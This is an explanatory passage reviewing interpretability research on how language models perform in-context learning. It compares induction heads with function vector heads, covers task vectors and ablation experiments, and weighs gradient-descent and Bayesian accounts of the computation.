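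Crosbie and Shutova also tried zero ablation, which replaces the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages. This made little difference to their results for the top heads. On Repetition with ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads from Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy to 54.3% with zeros and 51.5% with averages. The difference was bigger for random heads. Accuracy was 91.2% with zeros, almost the same as for the intact model, but 79.7% with averages. However, Crosbie and Shutova chose the random heads from any layer but the last in the zero-ablation experiment, and from the same layers as the induction heads in the other. Some of the 11.5-point difference may come from the replacement method, but much of it probably arises because the layers that contain induction heads matter more in general. If they had used only random heads from any layer as the control, this damage would have been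 wrongly attributed to the induction heads.

Choosing random heads from the same layers doesn't make them equivalent to the heads being tested. A head with a high prefix-matching score may differ from its neighbours in other ways, and some of the removed heads may also be function vector heads, whose removal could account for part of the loss. Crosbie and Shutova point out that removing one part of a model cannot show that no other part contributes to in-context learning.

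## Mechanisms of few-shot learning that do not copy from the context

The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should lead to "Cairo", which, like "maison" in the earlier translation example, does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* calls such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive. Literal induction fails on the capitals because, at the last colon, an induction head attends to the words that followed the earlier colons and promotes "Athens" and "Beijing". The model already learned in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. It needs the examples to show that the task is to name capitals and not, say, currencies.

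In 2023, two groups independently found that models represent this information as a vector, which researchers can take from one prompt and insert into another.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They averaged its residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of many prompts with examples of antonyms. When they added this average to the same place in prompts without examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average combines the output of every component up to that layer, so they then looked for the individual heads responsible:

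1. Take 100 prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task, such as "big: small, up: down, hot: cold", followed by a new word. Record a head's output at the last token of each prompt and average it.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts of the same task, as in "big: cold, up: small, hot: down, wet:". The examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer, "dry", rises.
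4. Repeat this for every head over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by their average effect.
5. Add up the averages from step 1 for the highest-ranked heads. The sum is the function vector of the task. Add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

If ā(t) is the head's average output on correct prompts for task t, its FV score is

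FV score = average over tasks and shuffled prompts of [P(right answer, with the head's output set to ā(t)) − P(right answer)].

In an invented example, inserting a head's average raises the probability of "dry" from 0.10 to 0.16 in one shuffled prompt, and the probability of "late" after "early" from 0.30 to 0.32 in another. The head's score on these two prompts is the mean of the increases, 0.04. The highest actual score is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Because no single head restores much of the task, Todd and colleagues sum the averages of the top 10 heads in GPT-J and the top 100 in the largest Llama 2.

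The table shows average accuracy before and after adding the function vector on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals). Todd and colleagues used only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so the percentages measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
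|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

The vector works much better when the prompt contains shuffled examples. These examples still show the format and the kind of word to answer with, so the vector has to supply less information. It also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x in 61.1% of cases with the antonym vector and in none without it.

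### What a function vector contains

The function vector makes certain words more likely, which explains much of its effect for capitals but very little of it for antonyms. Decoding the vector for capitals as if it were the model's final state gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top tokens. To test whether favouring such words is enough, Todd and colleagues constructed other vectors that favour the same words to the same degree. In GPT-J, a vector matched on the top 100 words produced the right capital 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the real function vector. For antonyms, the figures were 4.8% and 48.2%.

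Antonyms also show that the vector cannot be a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. Such a step v would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Adding it twice would lead back to the start, so 2v would be zero and v would have no effect. Function vectors also lose nearly all their effect when researchers add them in the late layers instead of earlier ones. The layers in between evidently do most of the computation that finds the answer, and the vector determines which task they carry out.

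*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some function vector (FV) heads support the right answer while others work against it. It describes one head that lowers the logit of the right answer on two rule-based tasks but helps produce the right antonym in a vocabulary task. An FV score averaged over tasks can hide such differences.

The representation also depends partly on how the prompt is written. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's vectors to prompts in 20 other formats, accuracy without examples rose from 6.2% to only 40.0%. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the 20 heads with the highest FV scores, which have the largest effect on the answer, hardly overlap with the 20 that represent a concept most consistently across formats.

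In translation, function vector heads seem to help determine the output language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), transferring these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made Llama models answer in English. The same transfer from Spanish–Italian to Japanese–Chinese did not make them answer in Italian. Changing the meaning of the translated word required transferring the outputs of other heads.

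### What the FV score leaves out

On few-shot prompts, the top ten function vector heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But only three of the ten have high prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Todd and colleagues conclude that induction heads help form function vectors and that other heads contribute too.

The FV score is a poor measure of whether an induction head matters because it reflects little of the head's copying. The score uses the head's average output over 100 prompts with different words, and averaging removes most of what depends on the words in a particular prompt. If a head copies "Athens" in one prompt and "Lima" in another, its average output represents neither, but may still represent something they have in common, such as being capitals.

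The experiment also replaces a head's output only at the last token. The FV score therefore misses the contribution of a head that acts at earlier tokens, for example by adding information to "Beijing" that a function vector head later reads. A low FV score shows that a head does not itself carry a reusable description of the task to the end of the prompt, but the head may still help produce that description.

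### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual stream at one token instead of selected heads. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an irrelevant query, "Plum →". They recorded the state of the last arrow at a middle layer, called it the task vector, and discarded the prompt. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the recorded one, which should make the model answer "Yellow".

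The irrelevant query matters because the recorded vector could otherwise already contain the answer. A vector recorded after "Plum" can help with "Corn" only if it encodes something that applies to both.

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks. With the task vector and no examples, the models kept around 80–90% of their ordinary few-shot accuracy. With neither the vector nor examples, they reached only 10–20%.

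In an ordinary prompt, the later layers can still attend to the examples, so they might not rely on the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task but inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector was for forms ending in "-ing", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. In these tasks, the later layers mostly rely on the vector even when the examples are available.

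The method affects how much the vector seems to explain. Todd and colleagues also tested whole-state averages on GPT-J and reached only 9.5% on prompts without examples. But they added the average to the existing state, while Hendel and colleagues replaced the state and used separate data to choose the best layer for each model and task. When the average is added, the original state remains and may interfere with the new task.

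Task vectors can't be used to identify which heads are responsible for few-shot learning. The hidden state at the arrow token contains the output of every head and MLP below that layer at that position, and those components may have used information that other heads wrote at earlier tokens. If induction heads had helped build the task vector, the experiment would have given the same result. Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the vector forms, and they tested only simple tasks with single-token answers.

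### How information from the examples reaches the last token

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposes that the answers in the examples, or label words, gather information about their examples in the shallow layers, and that the deep layers extract this information to make the prediction. In the capitals prompt, the position of "Beijing" would then represent both the city and its relation to China. At the end of the prompt, a head could read the relation from that position without copying the word.

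*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova et al., 2025) traces the flow of information in more detail on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and describes two stages. In the lower layers, each example takes in information from the examples before it (contextualisation). In the middle layers, the last token collects the information from all the examples (aggregation). Function vector heads take part in aggregation.

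*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea directly for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They let the last token attend only to the query and one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. They then fitted the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

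v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Here vᵢ is the vector from the i-th example, and the weight wᵢ depends on the example's position but is the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual function vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also restored most of the accuracy restored by the actual function vector. Each example seems to contribute its own description of the task.

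Some examples are more informative than others. In a capitalisation task, "Paris: Paris" fits both capitalising and plain copying, while "tree: Tree" fits only capitalising. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one. The function vector heads attended more to the clear examples, and this difference grew when information could pass between the examples.

To measure that effect, they blocked attention between examples while still letting the last token attend to all of them. This prevents an induction head from connecting one example to another, for instance by attending from the colon after "China" to "Athens". Function vectors still formed, and a weighted sum still described them well. Letting the examples exchange information improved the function vectors mainly by directing attention to the right examples, especially in ambiguous prompts. Function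 vectors can therefore form in this model without induction between examples, though such induction may help improve them. The experiment does not test the role of induction heads at the last token, because those heads could still attend to the examples.

### Descriptions of the computation

Function vectors and induction heads are proposals about which parts of the model perform few-shot learning. Other proposals describe what the model computes without specifying which parts compute it. The best known are implicit gradient descent and implicit Bayesian inference, and either could be true even if induction heads also contribute to few-shot learning.

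Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. In implicit gradient descent, the weights stay fixed, and the model does the same calculation in its activations, using the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues and, separately, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on linear regression. According to Hendel and colleagues' summary, these models learned a procedure similar to gradient descent.

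Suppose the task is to predict y = wx with an unknown w, and the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then x = 3. The error on the examples is ½ × Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η × Σxᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

wx = η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

With η = 0.2, this is 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6, the right answer. The sum has the form of attention, with the new x as the query, the earlier x values as the keys, and the earlier y values as the values. The product xᵢx determines how much each y counts. A simplified head could compute the sum in one pass if its attention weights did not have to sum to one. In an ordinary head they do, so the result would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, which could not reach 6 without further processing.

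This calculation resembles induction in that the head compares the current input with earlier inputs and uses the outputs that followed them. If each x and y are separate tokens, an earlier head also has to attach xᵢ to the position of yᵢ, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. If the comparison gave all the weight to an exact match, the head would copy the matching y. Evidence for gradient descent on regression tasks is therefore compatible with an induction-like circuit performing the descent. But it is little help in explaining how a language model gets from "Egypt" to "Cairo", because that answer depends on stored knowledge, not on a numerical relation the model can fit to the examples.

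Implicit Bayesian inference treats the task as a hidden cause of the prompt. The model acts as if it weighed up the possible tasks and averaged their predictions:

P(answer) = Σ P(task | examples) × P(answer | query, task).

For example, suppose the only possible tasks are naming capitals and naming largest cities, and both are equally likely at first. "Greece: Athens" fits both. If the next example is "China: Beijing", and "Beijing" has a probability of 0.9 under the capitals task and 0.1 under the largest-cities task, the probability that the task is capitals rises to 0.9. If the query is then "Turkey", and "Ankara" has the same two probabilities, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

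Xie and colleagues developed this account mathematically by modelling training text with hidden Markov models. On this account, a few examples can be enough because they only have to pick out a task that the model already knows from training.

A function vector could be how a transformer represents its conclusion about the task. This fits the findings of Wang and colleagues, in which function vector heads give more weight to examples that distinguish between possible tasks. In Bayesian inference with independent examples, each example also adds its own term to the log-odds of the tasks, much as each adds its own part to the function vector. This similarity is only suggestive, because attention heads compute weighted sums of their inputs and would tend to produce additive vectors under many other algorithms too. The Bayesian account also leaves open whether induction heads supply any of the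 evidence.

### Whether induction heads feed function vector heads

Induction heads could help cause few-shot learning even if they never promote the right answer themselves. They might find the relevant parts of the examples and pass on information that function vector heads turn into a description of the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that function vector heads generally sit in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, so many of them could use the induction heads' output. But this order is also consistent with the two kinds of heads working independently.

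To test directly whether induction heads work through function vector heads, researchers could remove the induction heads and measure how much less effectively the resulting function vector triggers the task. They would then restore the usual outputs of the function vector heads while keeping the induction heads disabled. If few-shot accuracy recovered, the induction heads must have worked through the function vector heads. No one appears to have published this test with heads selected by their prefix-matching and FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt compared the total damage from removing each kind of head, which cannot isolate this path.

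*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples give sums that are too large by one, such as "1+1=3". The model has to infer the extra step and apply it to new numbers. The paper identifies a circuit structured like induction, except that its heads write the function "add one" at the equals sign instead of a copied token. According to the paper, these heads fit the description of function vector heads, so in this task a function vector may be the output of an induction-like circuit. That would support the broad idea that induction transfers patterns, but not a role for heads that copy literally.

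Another experiment, on Gemma 2-2B, uses sequences that follow the abstract patterns ABA or ABB, regardless of which tokens fill them. "Symbolic induction heads" predict whether A or B comes next, and retrieval heads then convert that prediction into a token. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes adding a function vector to prompts without examples and then zeroing either group of heads at the last token.

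| Rule | No vector | Vector added | Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads removed | Vector added, 9 retrieval heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1% | 86% | 65% | 13% |
| ABB | 11% | 89% | 89% | 29% |

On ABB, the vector fully makes up for the missing symbolic induction heads, which suggests it supplies what they normally contribute. On ABA, it only partly makes up for them. In both cases, the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into an answer. But the experiment used the vector at 25 times its original size, and a signal that strong may compensate for a loss that the model's own signal could not. The experiment also starts with a finished function vector, so it cannot show whether the heads that produce the vector need input from induction heads. Symbolic induction heads are also a different group from the heads that repeat random tokens.

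*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) comes closest to testing whether standard induction heads are an upstream cause. Gao and Gao studied three open base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, mostly on prompts that label sentences "foo" or "bar" according to a feature such as sentiment. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as, in effect, induction heads that match on class.

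The evidence for this comes from changing one part of a prompt at a time. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt affected the answer through the values at the label positions. Replacing a sentence with one of the other class affected the answer through the keys, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class hardly changed the answer. The label positions therefore hold both the label and the class of its sentence, which is causal evidence for part of the earlier proposal about label words.

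The upper heads copy a label only if an earlier signal indicates that some label has appeared more than once. Without this signal, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and contribute little. Gao and Gao measured the signal in Qwen3-4B and removed different groups of 16 heads to see where it comes from. Its value was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not. Removing heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token lowered it from 18.3 to −0.3. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores changed it by 4.2, and removing random heads changed it by at most 0.7. So induction heads influence the signal, but much less than the simpler heads that detect repeated tokens.

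In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with high induction scores evidently suppress the retrieval of labels, at least on the prompts Gao and Gao used. An upstream cause would be expected to promote it. Removing 16 of these heads shifted the attention of later heads from the first token to the labels and raised the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by about one nat. The result may not apply to abstractive tasks, because Gao and Gao did not select the later heads by FV score and both possible labels appear in the prompt.

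Some heads may also perform both induction and task recognition, which would make the two groups' effects hard to separate. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the top induction heads also rank fairly high among the heads that help a model recognise which labels a task uses. Removing them would then damage task recognition directly, even if other heads were unaffected.

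The strongest indirect evidence against a necessary link between induction heads and function vector heads comes from training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that function vector heads still develop, and still matter for abstractive tasks, in a model with fewer and weaker induction heads. These function vector heads must get most of the information they use from elsewhere or from the weak induction heads that remain. An ordinary model might still route some of this information through its stronger induction heads.

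## Removing induction heads while sparing function vector heads

Some of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova attributed to the loss of induction heads could come from function vector (FV) heads among those they removed. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (ICML 2025).

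### How far the two kinds of heads overlap

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every head an induction score, based on 1,000 sequences in which a string of 50 random tokens appears twice in a row, and an FV score, based on few-shot tasks that Todd and colleagues collected. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and FV heads.

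In seven of the twelve models, no head is both an induction head and a function vector (FV) head. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads are also FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct.

Some of these zeros are weak evidence because the groups are small. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Three other models have between 128 and 144 heads, so each group has two or three. A single shared head in any of these four models would be an overlap of at least a third, so all four must be among the seven with no overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5% to 15% means the two groups of 20 share one to three heads. Two groups of 20 picked at random would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap in such a model is small but above chance.

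The two scores are also correlated. In most of the models, FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads are at about the same percentiles of FV scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical FV head therefore ranks roughly between 50th and 100th by induction score. That is too low to count as an induction head, but removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would still remove many FV heads.

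### Ablation with exclusion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model contains the four heads below and hundreds of others that contribute nothing to few-shot accuracy. Suppose also that the accuracy lost by removing several heads is the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

| Head | Induction score | FV score | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0 points |
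| B | 0.60 | 0.040 | 12 points |
| C | 0.20 | 0.030 | 8 points |
| D | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0 points |

Removing the two heads with the highest induction scores, A and B, lowers performance by 12 points, while removing two random heads has almost no effect. The whole loss comes from B, which also has the highest function vector (FV) score. A researcher who looked only at induction scores would miss this overlap and conclude that induction heads matter.

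Ablation with exclusion removes the top heads of one kind but skips any that also rank at the top for the other kind. The top two FV heads here are B and C, so an induction ablation that skips them removes A and D and leaves the score unchanged. The top two induction heads are A and B, so an FV ablation that skips them removes C and D and lowers the score by 8 points.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in real models, taking heads of one kind and always sparing the top 2% of the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts. They used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and 19 different ones to measure few-shot accuracy, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Eleven of the 19 came from the collection by Todd and colleagues, four were variations on tasks in it, and four tested whether a model can track which attribute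 belongs to which entity.

When heads that were both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads were not excluded, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing FV heads lowered it even more. The effects of removing induction heads and FV heads converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

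Removing induction heads while sparing FV heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. Yin and Steinhardt report that their findings also hold when they replace the removed heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other random heads. In the abstract of the published version, they conclude that few-shot in-context learning "is driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models".

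Two features of the design make the result for induction heads more convincing. First, exclusion protects only the 2% of heads with the highest FV scores, so a large induction ablation still removes many heads with moderately high FV scores, yet it did little harm. Second, the random heads did not have to come from the same layers as the induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that layers with many induction heads matter more than average, so this control should make induction heads look more important than they are, but in the larger models they still looked no more important than random heads.

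The result also indicates that, in fully trained models of this size, FV heads either get their information from somewhere other than the strongest induction heads or can work without what those heads provide. Otherwise, removing those induction heads should have made the intact FV heads much less useful and lowered accuracy, but accuracy hardly fell.

However, an average over 19 tasks can hide large effects on a few of them. If removing induction heads lowered scores by 30 points on two tasks and had no effect on the other 17, the average would fall by only 3.2 points. The result is therefore evidence about few-shot tasks of this general kind, but some individual tasks may still depend heavily on induction heads.

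### The effect of model size

The difference in few-shot accuracy between removing induction heads and removing FV heads grows with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two removals have similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt think this partly explains why earlier work on small models gave induction heads a central role. They also take it as evidence that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change with scale, which would undermine the argument that similar measurements at every size point to the same mechanism.

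Pythia 70M is a poor starting point for such a trend. Its FV scores are very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for FV heads to form. If so, its "FV heads" are only the highest-scoring heads in a model where no head really computes a function vector. Exclusion also spares only one head in this model. The effects may be similar because neither kind of head is well defined there, rather than because induction and function vectors contribute equally.

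Yin and Steinhardt describe a gap that widens with model size, so the trend is not limited to this one model. They also found that induction scores are similar in all the models and that FV scores show no clear trend with size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the highest FV scores, possibly because their head dimension is unusually large for models of their size. The growing importance of FV heads therefore doesn't seem to come from higher FV scores in larger models.

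Only five of the models have more than 1 billion parameters (three Pythia models, the largest GPT-2, and Llama 2), and none has more than 7 billion. The claim that induction heads matter no more than random ones in larger models is based on these five, so extending it to much larger models again means extrapolating from small ones.

### Whether the comparison favours function vector heads

The FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where the head attends among random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt compare the two groups by their effect on few-shot accuracy, which is close to the criterion they used to choose the FV heads.

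Yin and Steinhardt choose and test heads on separate tasks, which only partly solves this problem. The separation prevents them from picking heads that happen to suit the test tasks. But heads that improve answers on 26 few-shot tasks will probably improve them on 19 others too, whatever mechanism the heads use.

Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples. In most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy that the model has with correct examples. Yet they report that in Pythia 2.8B too, removing FV heads does more harm than removing induction heads. The ablation shows that the heads with the highest FV scores matter in this model, but not that they matter because they carry a reusable description of the task.

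The difference in how the heads were selected weakens the conclusion that function vectors drive few-shot learning. It weakens the finding about induction heads much less, because neither induction heads nor random heads are chosen by their effect on few-shot answers. If induction heads were the main mechanism, removing them should do more harm than removing random heads, even if another ranking found more important heads.

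A fairer comparison would also choose the induction heads by what their outputs do. Feucht, Todd and colleagues did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They gave a model a prompt containing a random sequence twice, recorded a head's output just before a token the model should copy, and inserted that output into a version of the prompt with different tokens in the first half. The head's token-copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of that token. In Llama-2-7b, this score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the token that should come next, so the two measures pick out similar but not identical sets of heads.

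Feucht and colleagues then removed the heads with the highest token-copying scores. Each prompt contained a list of ten words followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or copies. In Llama-2-7b, removing these heads ended the model's ability to copy meaningless strings of tokens but left its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms intact. The results were similar for Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b but less clear for Pythia-6.9b. Removing FV heads considerably worsened performance on the tasks that could not be solved by verbatim copying.

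This supports Yin and Steinhardt's result with different prompts and a different way of choosing induction heads. However, when Feucht and colleagues restricted the lists to single-token words, the difference between translation and copying was smaller, and they suggest that token-copying heads may also help with meaning-based tasks in that case. Their score also measures a causal effect on copying, not on few-shot answers, so FV heads keep part of their advantage.

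### Heads that neither test removes

Exclusion also means that neither test removes the heads that rank at the top on both scores. In the invented example, head B matters most, but neither ablation with exclusion removes it. The data don't show whether B matters because of its induction or its function vector. Every number in the table could be the same if B restored accuracy by finding the right example and passing on what followed it.

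Some heads act as both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute their effect to the FV mechanism. They argue this because removing induction heads with low FV scores harms in-context learning little, while removing FV heads with low induction scores harms it a lot. This evidence supports their interpretation but does not prove it, since a head that does both might combine the two mechanisms in a way that heads with only one cannot.

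They consider a version of this possibility, in which FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They object that FV heads without significant induction scores should then matter less, which they did not find. But sparing the top 2% of heads by induction score leaves most of the correlation between induction and FV scores in place. A typical FV head has a higher induction score than at least 90% of the other heads, and the FV ablation still removes such heads. A stricter test would remove only FV heads whose induction scores are average or lower.

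The six heads that write the function "add one" in off-by-one addition seem to fit the descriptions of both induction heads and function vector heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports that, with 16 examples, the intact model gives the off-by-one answer in 86% of cases. With the six heads removed, it gives the ordinary sum every time. If these heads rank high by FV score, ablation with exclusion would attribute their effect to function vectors, even though the circuit has the structure of induction.

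Excluding function vector heads can hide a contribution from the strongest induction heads in only five of the twelve models. In the other seven, the two sets of heads don't overlap, so the exclusion spares none of the top 2% of induction heads.

### Heads that can stand in for each other

Removing induction heads may do little harm because other heads compensate, as the weaker ones did in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network. The forum post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* similarly argues that language models have many redundant heads for a given task. Its task uses pairs of numbers such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), in which the second number is twice the first plus three. A forum post on one arithmetic task is weak evidence, but the concern that other heads compensate is reasonable.

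Redundancy among induction heads can't easily explain Yin and Steinhardt's result, because they removed up to 20% of a model's heads, or about 205 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B. If strong induction heads are as rare in Pythia as in Llama-3-8B, few would remain to compensate for those removed.

When induction heads are removed, FV heads might compensate for them, and excluding FV heads from the removal leaves the strongest ones intact to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's few-shot accuracy is 70%, and that it falls to 68% without the induction heads, to 45% without the FV heads, and to 25% without either. Removing the induction heads would then lower accuracy by only 2 points with the FV heads intact, but by 20 points with the FV heads already removed. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the top heads of both kinds together and compare the drop in accuracy with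 the sum of the drops from removing each kind separately.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed the FV heads, accuracy fell even though the strongest induction heads remained. By the same reasoning, induction heads cannot replace FV heads on these tasks, whether or not FV heads can replace induction heads.

### Reconciling the result with earlier ablations

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from some of those heads also behaving as function vector (FV) heads. This fits the results from their own models, where most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared when FV heads were spared. But they did not test the models that Crosbie and Shutova used, such as Llama-3-8B, which lost 30 points on two-label word pairs when induction heads were removed.

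A few shared heads could be enough to cause such a drop. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* finds that removing only the top induction head has little effect on ten-example prompts whose final sequence contains the pattern, but removing more than three of the top heads effectively ends the model's ability to detect it. If so few heads are responsible, Yin and Steinhardt's explanation requires only that those heads have high FV scores. They could equally be ordinary induction heads, and computing their FV scores would help to determine which they are.

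Crosbie and Shutova's attention knockout doesn't rule out the function vector (FV) explanation, because blocking attention to earlier labels would also disable FV heads that get task information from those labels.

Both studies may also be right about their own tasks. Crosbie and Shutova mostly used arbitrary labels such as "Foo", which the model has to find in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of the 45 tasks in their full collection as abstractive, including translation, capitals and past tenses. A few of the 32, such as sentiment classification, have answers that usually appear among the examples, but heads that retrieve tokens from the prompt should still probably matter less in this collection than on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks.

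Other differences could affect the results as well:

- Crosbie and Shutova matched their random heads by layer, so their larger effect can't come from a difference between layers.
- They replaced the outputs of removed heads with averages over ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt used averages over few-shot prompts. An average over few-shot prompts preserves whatever a head contributes to all of them, such as information about the format, so removing heads this way may do less harm.
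- They removed only 1% or 3% of the heads. Yin and Steinhardt's range includes these rates, so the number of heads alone doesn't explain the disagreement.
- The models had very different amounts of training. Feucht and colleagues list more than 15 trillion training tokens for Llama-3-8B and 0.3 trillion for Pythia 6.9B.

The most direct test would be to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's experiments on the same models and tasks while sparing the top FV heads. If the 30-point drop disappeared, the confound would explain it. If most of it remained, the difference would have to come from the tasks or the models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* uses Todd and colleagues' tasks and compares induction heads with random heads in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but it does not spare FV heads, so its comparison has the same confound.

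### The same protocol in newer models

A different group has since applied ablation with exclusion to its own models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 during training as the researchers repeatedly copied blocks of layers, with the copies then trained separately. The third is a looped model with 28 distinct layers, eight of which run twice.

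Kapl and colleagues removed 1% to 20% of the heads and measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks by how closely the words of each answer matched those of the correct answer. In all three models, removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered performance more than removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads. This replicates the ranking of the two kinds of heads, but they chose the heads by the same method, which gave FV heads the same advantage.

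When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. All three models had the same training data, so the way a model gets its depth can evidently change how much it relies on these heads.

Copying layers also copies the heads in them. Of the twelve strongest induction heads in the finished grown model, ten descend from two heads in the original four-layer network. The grown model was the best of the three at using examples on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With eight examples, it scored about 7 percentage points above the ordinary model. Kapl and colleagues did not include GSM8K in their main ablations, so that advantage may have nothing to do with the model's induction heads.

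## Falling loss and few-shot accuracy as two measures of in-context learning

Removing function vector (FV) heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does. The 2022 hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues was about a different measure, the fall in loss over the course of a text, so this result does not directly contradict it. Whether the two conflict depends on how closely falling loss tracks few-shot accuracy.

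### Where the measures come from

Both measures come from work at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) examined how loss depends on model size, training data and compute. They normally averaged the loss over a context of 1,024 tokens, but sometimes reported it for particular positions. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss on text follows a power law plus a constant as the position increases. The loss drops steeply over the first tokens and then ever more slowly, and each doubling of the position removes the same fraction of the loss above that constant.

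Four months after Kaplan's paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term "in-context learning" for something more specific. They gave the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 an instruction or some worked examples, followed by a new case to complete. A few-shot prompt typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt held one example, and a zero-shot prompt held only an instruction. Five people, including Kaplan and Brown, co-wrote both papers and "In-context Learning and Induction Heads".

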